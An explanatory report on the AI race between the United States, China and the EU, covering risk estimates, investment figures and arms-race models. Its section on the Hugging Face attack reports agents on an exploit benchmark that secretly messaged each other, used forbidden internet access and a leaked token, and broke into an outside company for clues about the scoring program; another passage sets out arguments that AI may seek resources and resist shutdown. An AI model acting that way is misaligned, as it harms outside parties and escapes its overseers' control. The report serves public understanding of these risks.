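# The AI race between the United States, China and the European Union, and what could moderate it

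## What the AI race is and why haste could endanger everyone

The AI race is the competition between states, and between the companies based in them, to develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence. The United States and China are the main competitors. The European Union has fewer leading AI companies, but its market is large enough for its rules to affect foreign developers. Governments expect AI to increase economic output and military strength, and they fear what a rival could do with a long lead. Many researchers also worry that developers in a hurry could build systems that nobody can control, and that the damage would spread beyond the country that built them.

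### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and also the companies that train them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China. A model is a program that learns its abilities from large amounts of data, with few rules written by hand. An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools so that it can take many steps, such as running code or sending messages, without a person approving each one. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models.

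Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A few researchers maintain that it already exists, but most do not. Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, but researchers who warn about superintelligence mean only AI of this far more capable kind. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people can no longer correct.

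### Three contests with one name

Companies and governments compete over whose models, chips and cloud services the world buys. Second place in that contest can still be very profitable, and a customer in Brazil or Indonesia may well use products from both sides.

Armed forces compete for military advantage by using AI to steer drones, sort intelligence or find weaknesses in an enemy's software. Falling behind can be dangerous, but most of these systems are specialised, and a rival can often counter or copy them.

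The contest to reach superintelligence first is the most speculative part of the AI race and has the highest stakes. Some writers argue that AI able to improve its own successors could turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close. On that view, the contest would have a single winner, who could dictate terms to everyone else. It is disputed whether the United States, China and the European Union all want to win it.

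The same chips and often the same models serve all three purposes, so an investment meant to sell office software can look to other countries like a bid for dominance. Political language also makes the contests harder to tell apart. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" could refer to any of them.

### How the race took shape

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States responded in October 2022 by restricting exports to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. Two years later a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

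In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on reasoning tests even though export controls had restricted the company's access to chips. Within days, OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate, a venture that planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. In July the Trump administration issued an action plan titled "Winning the Race", whose main aims included fewer regulations and faster construction. The American and Chinese governments have also held talks on AI, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to in November 2023 and which took place in Geneva the following May. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open a new dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using "super intelligence" in a broad sense.

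### What sets this race apart

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China. The first is that a country may lose the race. The second is that the race may start a war, for instance because one side fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, or because commanders hand decisions to machines to save time. Both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, which is new, is that the winner may lose control of the AI it has built, in which case everyone loses.

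Rendall and colleagues argue that developers train AI by rewarding it for results, but the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, so a system may behave differently once its circumstances change. Whatever its goal, more resources will usually help it succeed and a shutdown will stop it, so a capable system has reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It could harm people without being hostile to them. Rendall and colleagues grant that none of this is certain. They quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI of this kind poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, humans cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues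 reply, fairly, that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, but this does not show that the threat is probable.

If the danger is real, a country that rushes AI development puts other countries' people at risk as well as its own. A faulty tank mostly endangers its own crew. Nuclear weapons came closer to a shared hazard, since fallout crosses borders and a false alarm could have started a war, but a warhead stays where its owner puts it. If an AI developer skips a month of safety tests and so adds a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe, its country keeps whatever advantage the month brings, while the added danger falls on more than eight billion people. About 4% of them live in the United States, 5 to 6% in the European Union and 17% in China, so any of the three governments that counted only its own citizens would leave out more than four-fifths of the expected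 deaths.

Economists call such a cost an externality, and pollution is the usual example. The comparison is imperfect because a polluter generally survives its own pollution, while a government that lost control of superintelligence would perish or lose power along with everyone else. Governments therefore have selfish reasons to be careful, but even a country that takes every precaution remains exposed to the mistakes of careless ones.

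### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents leaving their assigned task and causing harm outside the company that ran them occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some were impossible. The company intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

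METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for developers. They divided the work among themselves, and some put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the group.

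According to their written reasoning, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring program. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained it as well. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but carried on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called using a leaked password-like token "arguably unauthorized" and, in the same passage, weighed that concern against the goal of finding a solution. Others refused and left the message board.

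People were slow to notice. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an autonomous agent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company learned whose agent it was only days later. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, six days after the last significant action against Hugging Face.

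The incident shows large numbers of agents acting well outside their authorised scope against an outside company, with no human directing them. It does not show an uncontrollable superintelligence. The agents got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests. Activity fell sharply on July 12, when many runs ended for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. The models also ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings of its public ChatGPT service. It also judged that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and METR's remit did not cover the safeguards or whether the agents would have done worse things in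 other circumstances.

Informed readers have drawn very different conclusions from the same facts. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security firm Recorded Future judges that the techniques were largely those of human hackers, and notes that the only customer content the agents reached, by Hugging Face's account, was five datasets. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compares the case with the single agents that cheated on tests six months earlier, and writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. That is a judgement about the trend, which the incident alone cannot confirm. But Recorded Future's reading offers little comfort in a race. If ordinary management lapses were enough to let this happen, pressure to move faster would make such lapses more likely.

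Nobody has shown that competition caused these lapses. OpenAI does not say it did, and METR did not examine the question. But OpenAI reports that the repairs came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", which a company or country afraid of being overtaken would be reluctant to accept. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

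### How likely is a catastrophe?

Experts disagree about the odds by several orders of magnitude, partly because they answer different questions. The largest set of answers comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which asks authors at leading AI conferences and journals for the chance that future advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For the 2023 round, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. For the next round, held in December 2024 but not published until September 2026, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

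These figures deserve some caution. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited replied, and staff of frontier companies were probably under-represented. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round because, he said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many questions took the perspective of people who already believe in the danger. If others who shared his view also stayed away, the results are skewed towards alarm. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, yet they put the automation of every occupation at 2098. Since their answers to two such similar questions differ by 56 years, they are unlikely to hold precise views about extinction.

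In May and June 2026, a standing panel of forecasters estimated the chance of a narrower outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of AI Impacts because they exclude a future in which people survive but lose power for good. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. However, the rapid scenario also assumes much more capable AI, so the fivefold difference can't be attributed to haste alone.

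Individual estimates of the risk range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on secondary lists. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it as high as 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, a figure that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) repeats from a press report.

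Other specialists reject such estimates. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that scientific claims must be open to disproof. In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said it would be difficult in practice to make a virus that could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

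No estimate in this range is very reliable by itself, but governments and companies can decide whether to hurry or slow down without being certain how large the danger is. Even a 1 or 2% risk would be far above what regulators accept from a reactor or an airliner. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey, reported in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The United States, China and the European Union are nevertheless investing more.

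## How much the United States, China and the EU are spending

In the third quarter of 2026, four American companies spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets (capital expenditure), mostly data centres and chips. Alibaba and Tencent, two of the biggest Chinese investors, spent about $20 billion between them in the same quarter. The European Union was still waiting for companies to bid for seven large computing sites. It had first proposed a smaller version of that plan in February 2025. A handful of executives set the budgets in the United States. Executives also set them in China, but with closer state involvement, while the European sites depend on governments finding money.

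### The United States

The four companies are Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their third-quarter spending at $78.7 billion for Amazon, $51.4 billion for Alphabet, $45.2 billion for Microsoft and $34.9 billion for Meta. Their combined spending that quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier and equal to 84% of their total for 2024. The Fortune article *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for Alphabet and Microsoft.

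Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have told investors they expect to spend a combined $720 to 740 billion in 2026. Amazon forecasts about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 to 205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to 145 billion. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same total. In January the combined forecast was about $640 billion, so the four companies have since added roughly $80 to 100 billion to their plans.

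Executives and boards make these decisions, sometimes without detailed plans. In April, Meta and Alphabet each raised their budgets by $10 billion. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that the company did not have "a very precise plan" for developing each AI product, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so shareholders who object can sell their shares but cannot overrule him. Microsoft made the only cut in October, lowering its budget by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

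By the end of October, the companies had given no figures for their 2027 budgets, though Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars "seems likely" unless the industry seriously slows its own pace. This is one analyst's guess, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. The four had spent just over $515 billion by September, and their guidance implies roughly $205 to 225 billion more in the last quarter. If they held that rate through 2027, they would spend $820 to 900 billion. To reach a trillion, their average quarter would have to be 11 to 22% larger, and they raised spending by 22% between the second and third quarters of 2026 alone. The guess assumes that investors, chip makers and power companies can keep up.

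Federal spending on AI is much smaller, and hard to add up because it is spread across many agencies. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories over several years. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The four companies spent about that much every six days in the third quarter, and the request is less than 2% of what they plan to spend in 2026. The Stargate data-centre venture relies on private money, although President Trump announced it at the White House.

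The US government supports AI companies more through the tax code than through grants. A July 2025 law lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, which lowers the early cost of buying chips for a data centre. The administration has also offered federal land and faster permits. Tallies of federal AI spending don't include any of this support, though the tax deduction reduces federal revenue.

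### China

Tencent, which owns WeChat, spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, or about $12.1 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* reports that this was 54% more than in the previous quarter, and City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* notes that it exceeded the 79 billion yuan Tencent spent in all of 2025. A year earlier, Tencent's quarterly spending was roughly $1.8 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*, so it has risen more than sixfold. The timing of a large chip delivery can distort a single quarter's figure, but it is unlikely to be the only reason for a rise this large.

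Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the same quarter, 60% more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. The company had promised 380 billion yuan over three years, an average of about 127 billion a year. At that quarter's rate, it would spend around 200 billion a year. It plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032.

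ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, is not listed on a stock exchange and does not have to publish such figures. Asianet Newsable's *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, up from 150 billion in 2025. ByteDance may have changed the plan since. If it spent a quarter of the planned amount in the third quarter, the three Chinese companies together invested about 172 billion yuan, or $26 billion, in that quarter, an eighth of the four American companies' total.

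Much of the gap comes from the size of the companies. City News Service calculates that Tencent and Google each put roughly 40% of their quarterly revenue into AI infrastructure. Tencent, at least, spends less because its revenue is smaller.

The Chinese state invests mainly through funds that buy stakes in companies. The largest one devoted to chips, the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $51 billion). In January 2025 it helped set up a separate AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, so adding the two together counts some money twice. Two months later the state planning agency announced a venture fund that it hoped would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, for quantum technology and hydrogen storage as well as AI. These sums are spread over many years, so they are smaller relative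 to the companies' budgets than they first appear. If the chip fund invested everything within ten years, it would spend about 34 billion yuan a year, less than half of what Tencent spent in one quarter.

Local governments also provide support. In 2025 Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in vouchers that pay part of a company's computing bill, and several provinces with large data centres cut electricity prices by up to half for sites using Chinese chips. Private companies account for most of the visible spending in China, but the state's exact share is unclear because no official total covers all such support.

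The Communist Party's recommendations for China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), issued in October 2025, call for an "AI Plus" campaign to bring AI into every part of the economy, and for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. A State Council document of August 2025 set the campaign's adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices at more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These goals of widespread use and self-sufficiency fit a commercial contest better than a race to superintelligence, although a country that met them would also have much of the hardware for such a race.

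Executives at Tencent and Alibaba decide how much to invest, but the Chinese government has more ways to influence them than the US government has to influence Amazon. The Chinese state owns the country's large telecom companies, which also build data centres, and it has considerable influence over where new data centres are built. In 2025, Chinese regulators influenced private spending without using public money by telling major technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips.

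### The European Union

On 11 February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI, a programme meant to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. She said companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and InvestAI would add €50 billion. According to Dagens in *EU goes all in on €200 billion AI drive*, InvestAI combines money from EU programmes, national contributions and private capital, so reaching the target depends on projects that can attract outside investors. Some of the private money would probably have gone into European AI anyway.

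InvestAI included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres where European companies, universities and public bodies could train and run AI models. The Commission first proposed four, but the tender it opened on 30 July 2026 allows for up to seven. Their total cost is reported as more than €30 billion ($34 billion) (Shelton, 2026, *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*), with about €10 billion coming from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The Czech newspaper e15 describes the €10 billion as half the support originally planned (*Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*). This is correct only if the original €20 billion was to be entirely public, which is doubtful because InvestAI combined public and private money.

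The EU will join national governments in buying computing time from the winners, but it will not pay for the buildings. The purchases will go through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which already buys supercomputers for Europe. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) calls the public sector an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed purchases should make private investors more willing to take the risk.

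Much less money is certain than the headline suggests. Under the tender, up to four medium-sized sites can each receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Up to three large sites can each receive up to €200 million and then €800 million. If all seven go ahead, the maximum is €5 billion, of which only €1 billion belongs to the first phase. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) likewise puts the EU's firm commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed.

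Public money may also cover less of the cost than the official 34%. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's interviews with bidders and industry experts, reports that the contribution applies only to AI chips, so bidders must find other money for buildings, grid connections, staff and electricity. The experts also doubt that many European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They estimate that training makes up about 30% of current demand and running finished models 70%, whereas the tender requires an even split.

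No gigafactory exists yet, and the process has been delayed repeatedly. The Commission had planned to open the tender in late 2025. It opened the tender later than planned, with bids due by 12 November 2026, and in October it extended that deadline for the first time. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had received no bids by then, though with three weeks left this was weak evidence of a lack of interest. Companies and public bodies had put forward more than 70 proposals in an earlier consultation. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that the deadline for medium-sized sites was extended again in November, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. The deadline for large sites moved to 30 December, according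 to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable. She told reporters in Lisbon that projects worth billions needed several countries and companies to cooperate, and that she hoped work would start within a year, ECO reported in *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Winners will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to begin operations, so some sites may not open before late 2028.

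EuroHPC already oversees 19 smaller public "AI factories" attached to supercomputers in Europe. According to Agence Europe, the most powerful of them has 25,000 high-performance processors. The new medium-sized sites must eventually have at least 75,000 each, and the large ones at least 100,000. At full size, the seven new sites would have at least 600,000 processors in total.

Many parties must agree before anyone builds an AI gigafactory in the EU. Spain's bid brings together the national government, the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, the telecom company Telefónica and the software firm Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. State-controlled companies, including the postal group Poste Italiane and the energy company Eni, dominate Italy's bid, according to Key4biz's *Gigafactory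 AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato*. Deutsche Telekom was considering a bid in November but was wary of the economics, TelecomTV reported in *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. One Czech bidder, České Radiokomunikace, has already started on a data centre near Prague and will run it whether or not it wins, so not all of that site's capacity could be attributed to the EU programme.

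### The three side by side

The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar and euros at $1.13. Its rows overlap and should not be added up.

| Power | What the figure covers | Amount | In dollars | Period or date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $210 billion | $210 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Spent |
| United States | The same four companies' guidance | $720–740 billion | $720–740 billion | 2026 | Over two-thirds spent by September |
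| China | Tencent's capital expenditure | 81.4 billion yuan | $12.1 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Spent |
| China | Alibaba's capital expenditure | 50.5 billion yuan | $7.5 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Spent |
| China | ByteDance's reported plan | 160 billion yuan | $24 billion | 2026, reported in December 2025 | Planned |
| China | Third phase of the state chip fund | 344 billion yuan | $51 billion | Founded in May 2024, invests over many years | Registered capital |
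| EU | InvestAI | €200 billion | $226 billion | Launched in February 2025, runs for several years | Target for public and private money |
| EU | Gigafactories, total | Over €30 billion | $34 billion | Tender of July 2026, runs into the 2030s | No site built |
| EU | Gigafactories, firm EU funding | About €1 billion | $1.1 billion | First phase | Committed |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

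InvestAI's target for several years is nearly the same amount in dollars as the American companies spent in the third quarter alone. Only the quarterly company figures record money already spent on assets.

Even those figures differ in what they include. About $51 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion went to its cloud division, and much of the rest presumably paid for warehouses and delivery. Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon appears to include equipment on finance leases, whereas the company's forecast for the year counts cash purchases. Some computing power is not counted as capital expenditure. Meta is paying for only a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Judging by the two cash-flow figures Tencent published, its third-quarter accounts include about 86 billion yuan in advance payments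 for computing power, which it counts as operating costs. These payments were larger than its entire capital expenditure, so capital expenditure figures may miss a good part of what Chinese companies pay for compute.

The American total also leaves out Oracle, xAI and many smaller data-centre companies. Adding OpenAI's announced commitments would count some spending twice, because OpenAI rents much of its computing power from Microsoft and others whose spending is already included.

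The American companies build all over the world, and a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands counts as American investment here, although it uses Dutch electricity and falls under EU law. Europe's own programme will also send money to American companies, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories.

A dollar also buys different amounts of computing in different places. Meta attributed part of its April increase to higher component prices, and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *阿里Q3賺翻淨利躍增2.1倍…擴大AI建設 自由現金淨流出擴大* that higher chip prices explained part of Alibaba's, so some of the growth in spending reflects higher prices. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, so they avoid paying part of Nvidia's profit margin. Alibaba is training its next model on chips from its own design unit, according to Global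 Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. Export controls limit which foreign chips Chinese companies can buy. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.

These problems make any exact ratio unreliable, but they do not change the ranking. Even if every yuan bought twice as much computing as its equivalent in dollars, the three Chinese companies' capital expenditure would buy only about a quarter as much as the four American companies'. Counting Tencent's advance payments would narrow the gap further but not close it.

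### Shares of the world's AI compute

Comparing computing capacity avoids some of the problems with comparing spending. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI compiled a list of large AI computers and estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of their combined performance and China had 15%. The EU's share in the same data was around 5%. The list covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners often disclose little about their machines, so China's true share could be higher. The data also predate nearly all of the 2026 spending described above.

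These shares are based on where the computers are located, but whoever controls them may be based elsewhere. A Chinese company can rent American chips in Malaysia, and American companies own many of the data centres that European businesses use. If the shares were based on ownership, the American share would probably be larger and the European share smaller.

Stan reports that the seven gigafactories would together more than double the EU's AI compute. On the 2025 figures, doubling it would raise the EU's share of the world total from 5% to a little under 10% if nobody else added any. The American companies plan to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, so the EU could complete the whole programme and still fall further behind.

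### Who could slow the spending

Private companies are funding the US build-out from their revenue and borrowing, so the government could not slow it just by cutting its own budget. The third-quarter total would have been almost the same if every federal AI programme had closed in June. To slow the build-out, the government would have to restrict the companies or raise their costs, through taxes, permits, rules on AI development or control over chips. Some of the largest companies in the world would oppose each of these measures.

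So few people set these budgets that an agreement among a handful of chief executives could affect hundreds of billions of dollars. A Bloomberg analyst said in NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* that data-centre companies had indicated in July that they might slow spending if necessary. But these companies have also signed contracts that run for years. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its 2026 capital budget, and to $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Not all of this is for AI, and some contracts may allow cancellation or delay. Even so, a company that decided to stop buying would still receive chips and owe payments for some time.

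Beijing could probably act faster, because it can instruct companies directly as well as withdraw its own funds. EU governments have already slowed the gigafactories by taking longer than planned over their budgets. But they have very little influence over the global total, since the EU's firm commitment of €1 billion equals what the four American companies spent in about half a day in the third quarter.

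## Why spending by one power raises spending by the others

A country that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours, because they cannot be sure what it will do with the weapons. If they arm in response, the country is no safer than before and has a reason to buy more. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can keep governments arming even when all of them would prefer to spend less.

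AI makes the problem worse because outsiders find it hard to tell what a rival has or what the rival wants it for. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. A nervous government will tend to assume the worst. In the late 1950s, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, but many American politicians believed it was far behind, and that belief helped to raise American military spending.

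### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered modern weather forecasting, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let x be one country's arms spending and y its rival's:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which the two countries' spending changes. In the first equation, k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's spending. The term −ax is the restraining effect of cost, since a country that already spends a lot finds it harder to add more. The constant g covers every motive that does not depend on the rival's spending, such as ambition or an old grievance, and goodwill can make it negative. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same roles for the rival.

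Spending settles at a stable level if ab > kl, meaning that the product of the two countries' restraint terms exceeds the product of their reaction terms. The two countries then spend x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If kl is larger than ab and both countries have some motive of their own to arm, spending grows without limit.

If the two countries are identical, the formula simplifies and each country's spending settles at g/(a − k). Suppose that a = 1 and g = 10. If the countries ignored each other (k = 0), each would spend 10. With k = 0.5, each spends 20, half of it in reaction to the other. With k = 0.9, each spends 100, although neither has become more ambitious. If k reaches 1, restraint no longer outweighs reaction and spending never stops growing.

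Several years of rising budgets do not prove that a race is out of control, because spending can rise for a long time before it settles. When k is 0.5, the gap between current spending and its final level halves every 1.4 units of time, but when k is 0.9 this takes 6.9 units.

Both sides must also react strongly for spending to rise this high. If one country's coefficient is 0.9 and the other's is only 0.1, with everything else unchanged, their spending settles at about 21 and 12. If the other country doesn't react at all, there is no feedback loop, however strongly the first one reacts. Much of the argument about the AI race is therefore about how strongly China responds to the United States.

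The countries in Richardson's model react mechanically, without planning ahead, negotiating or facing a fixed budget limit. Later models of AI races add a finishing line and a disaster that could strike both sides. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) extends Richardson's model to include the time countries take to respond and the informational and psychological side of a conflict. Delays matter for AI because a data centre takes years to plan and build, so a government may still be paying for its answer to a threat that has since faded.

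The model fits some real budgets better than others. Richardson compared it with the combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. The yearly increases grew almost exactly in line with the total, as his equations predict, but five years of budgets give only four increases. Later researchers found it harder to detect a consistent reaction in American and Soviet budgets, where a country's own spending the year before often predicted its next budget better than its rival's spending did. Rival budgets can also rise together because of a shared cause. A technical advance that makes AI more useful gives companies in California and Hangzhou the same reason to invest, even if neither is reacting to the other.

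### What happened in early 2025

Judged by timing alone, the announcements of early 2025 seem to fit Richardson's equations. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate the next day, and the European Commission launched InvestAI three weeks later.

Stargate cannot have been a reply to R1, because a $500 billion venture takes more than a day to arrange. The press had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a giant computing project with the same name. On 3 January 2025, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in that financial year. When investors did notice R1, they began to doubt that AI needed so many chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The big American companies still kept to their spending plans.

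DeepSeek was adapting to earlier American policy rather than responding to Stargate. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the company built R1 and its predecessor V3 with H800 chips, which Nvidia had developed for the Chinese market to comply with export controls. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, wrote in testimony to a US House committee that Chinese developers try to get more out of limited computing power because they have fewer advanced chips and much less capital than their American competitors. American pressure therefore helped produce more efficient models, a response that would not show up in a comparison of budgets.

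InvestAI is the best candidate for a direct response to Stargate. Two days before its launch, President Emmanuel Macron presented €109 billion of mostly private investment in France and compared it with Stargate, adjusted for the size of the country. But Mario Draghi's report had called for more European investment in AI months earlier, and the EU was already setting up its smaller AI factories. Stargate probably affected the size of the headline figure and how leaders presented it, but there is less reason to think it led Europe to spend much more than it otherwise would have.

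*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan of finance for the AI industry, made within days of the Stargate announcement. The plan covered five years and included loans, so it was not comparable with a company's capital budget. A few days would also have been little time to prepare it in response to Stargate. Alibaba announced a three-year spending programme on 24 February, five weeks after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's success in China may have influenced that decision more than Stargate did.

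These few weeks therefore provide little evidence that each power raised its spending because another had just done so.

### How strongly China reacts

A slower reaction is easier to see in chips. Chan reports that China, facing American-led export controls, is trying to bring nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain home. China already wanted its own chip industry when it created its first national chip fund in 2014, but the 2022 controls gave it a much stronger reason to hurry.

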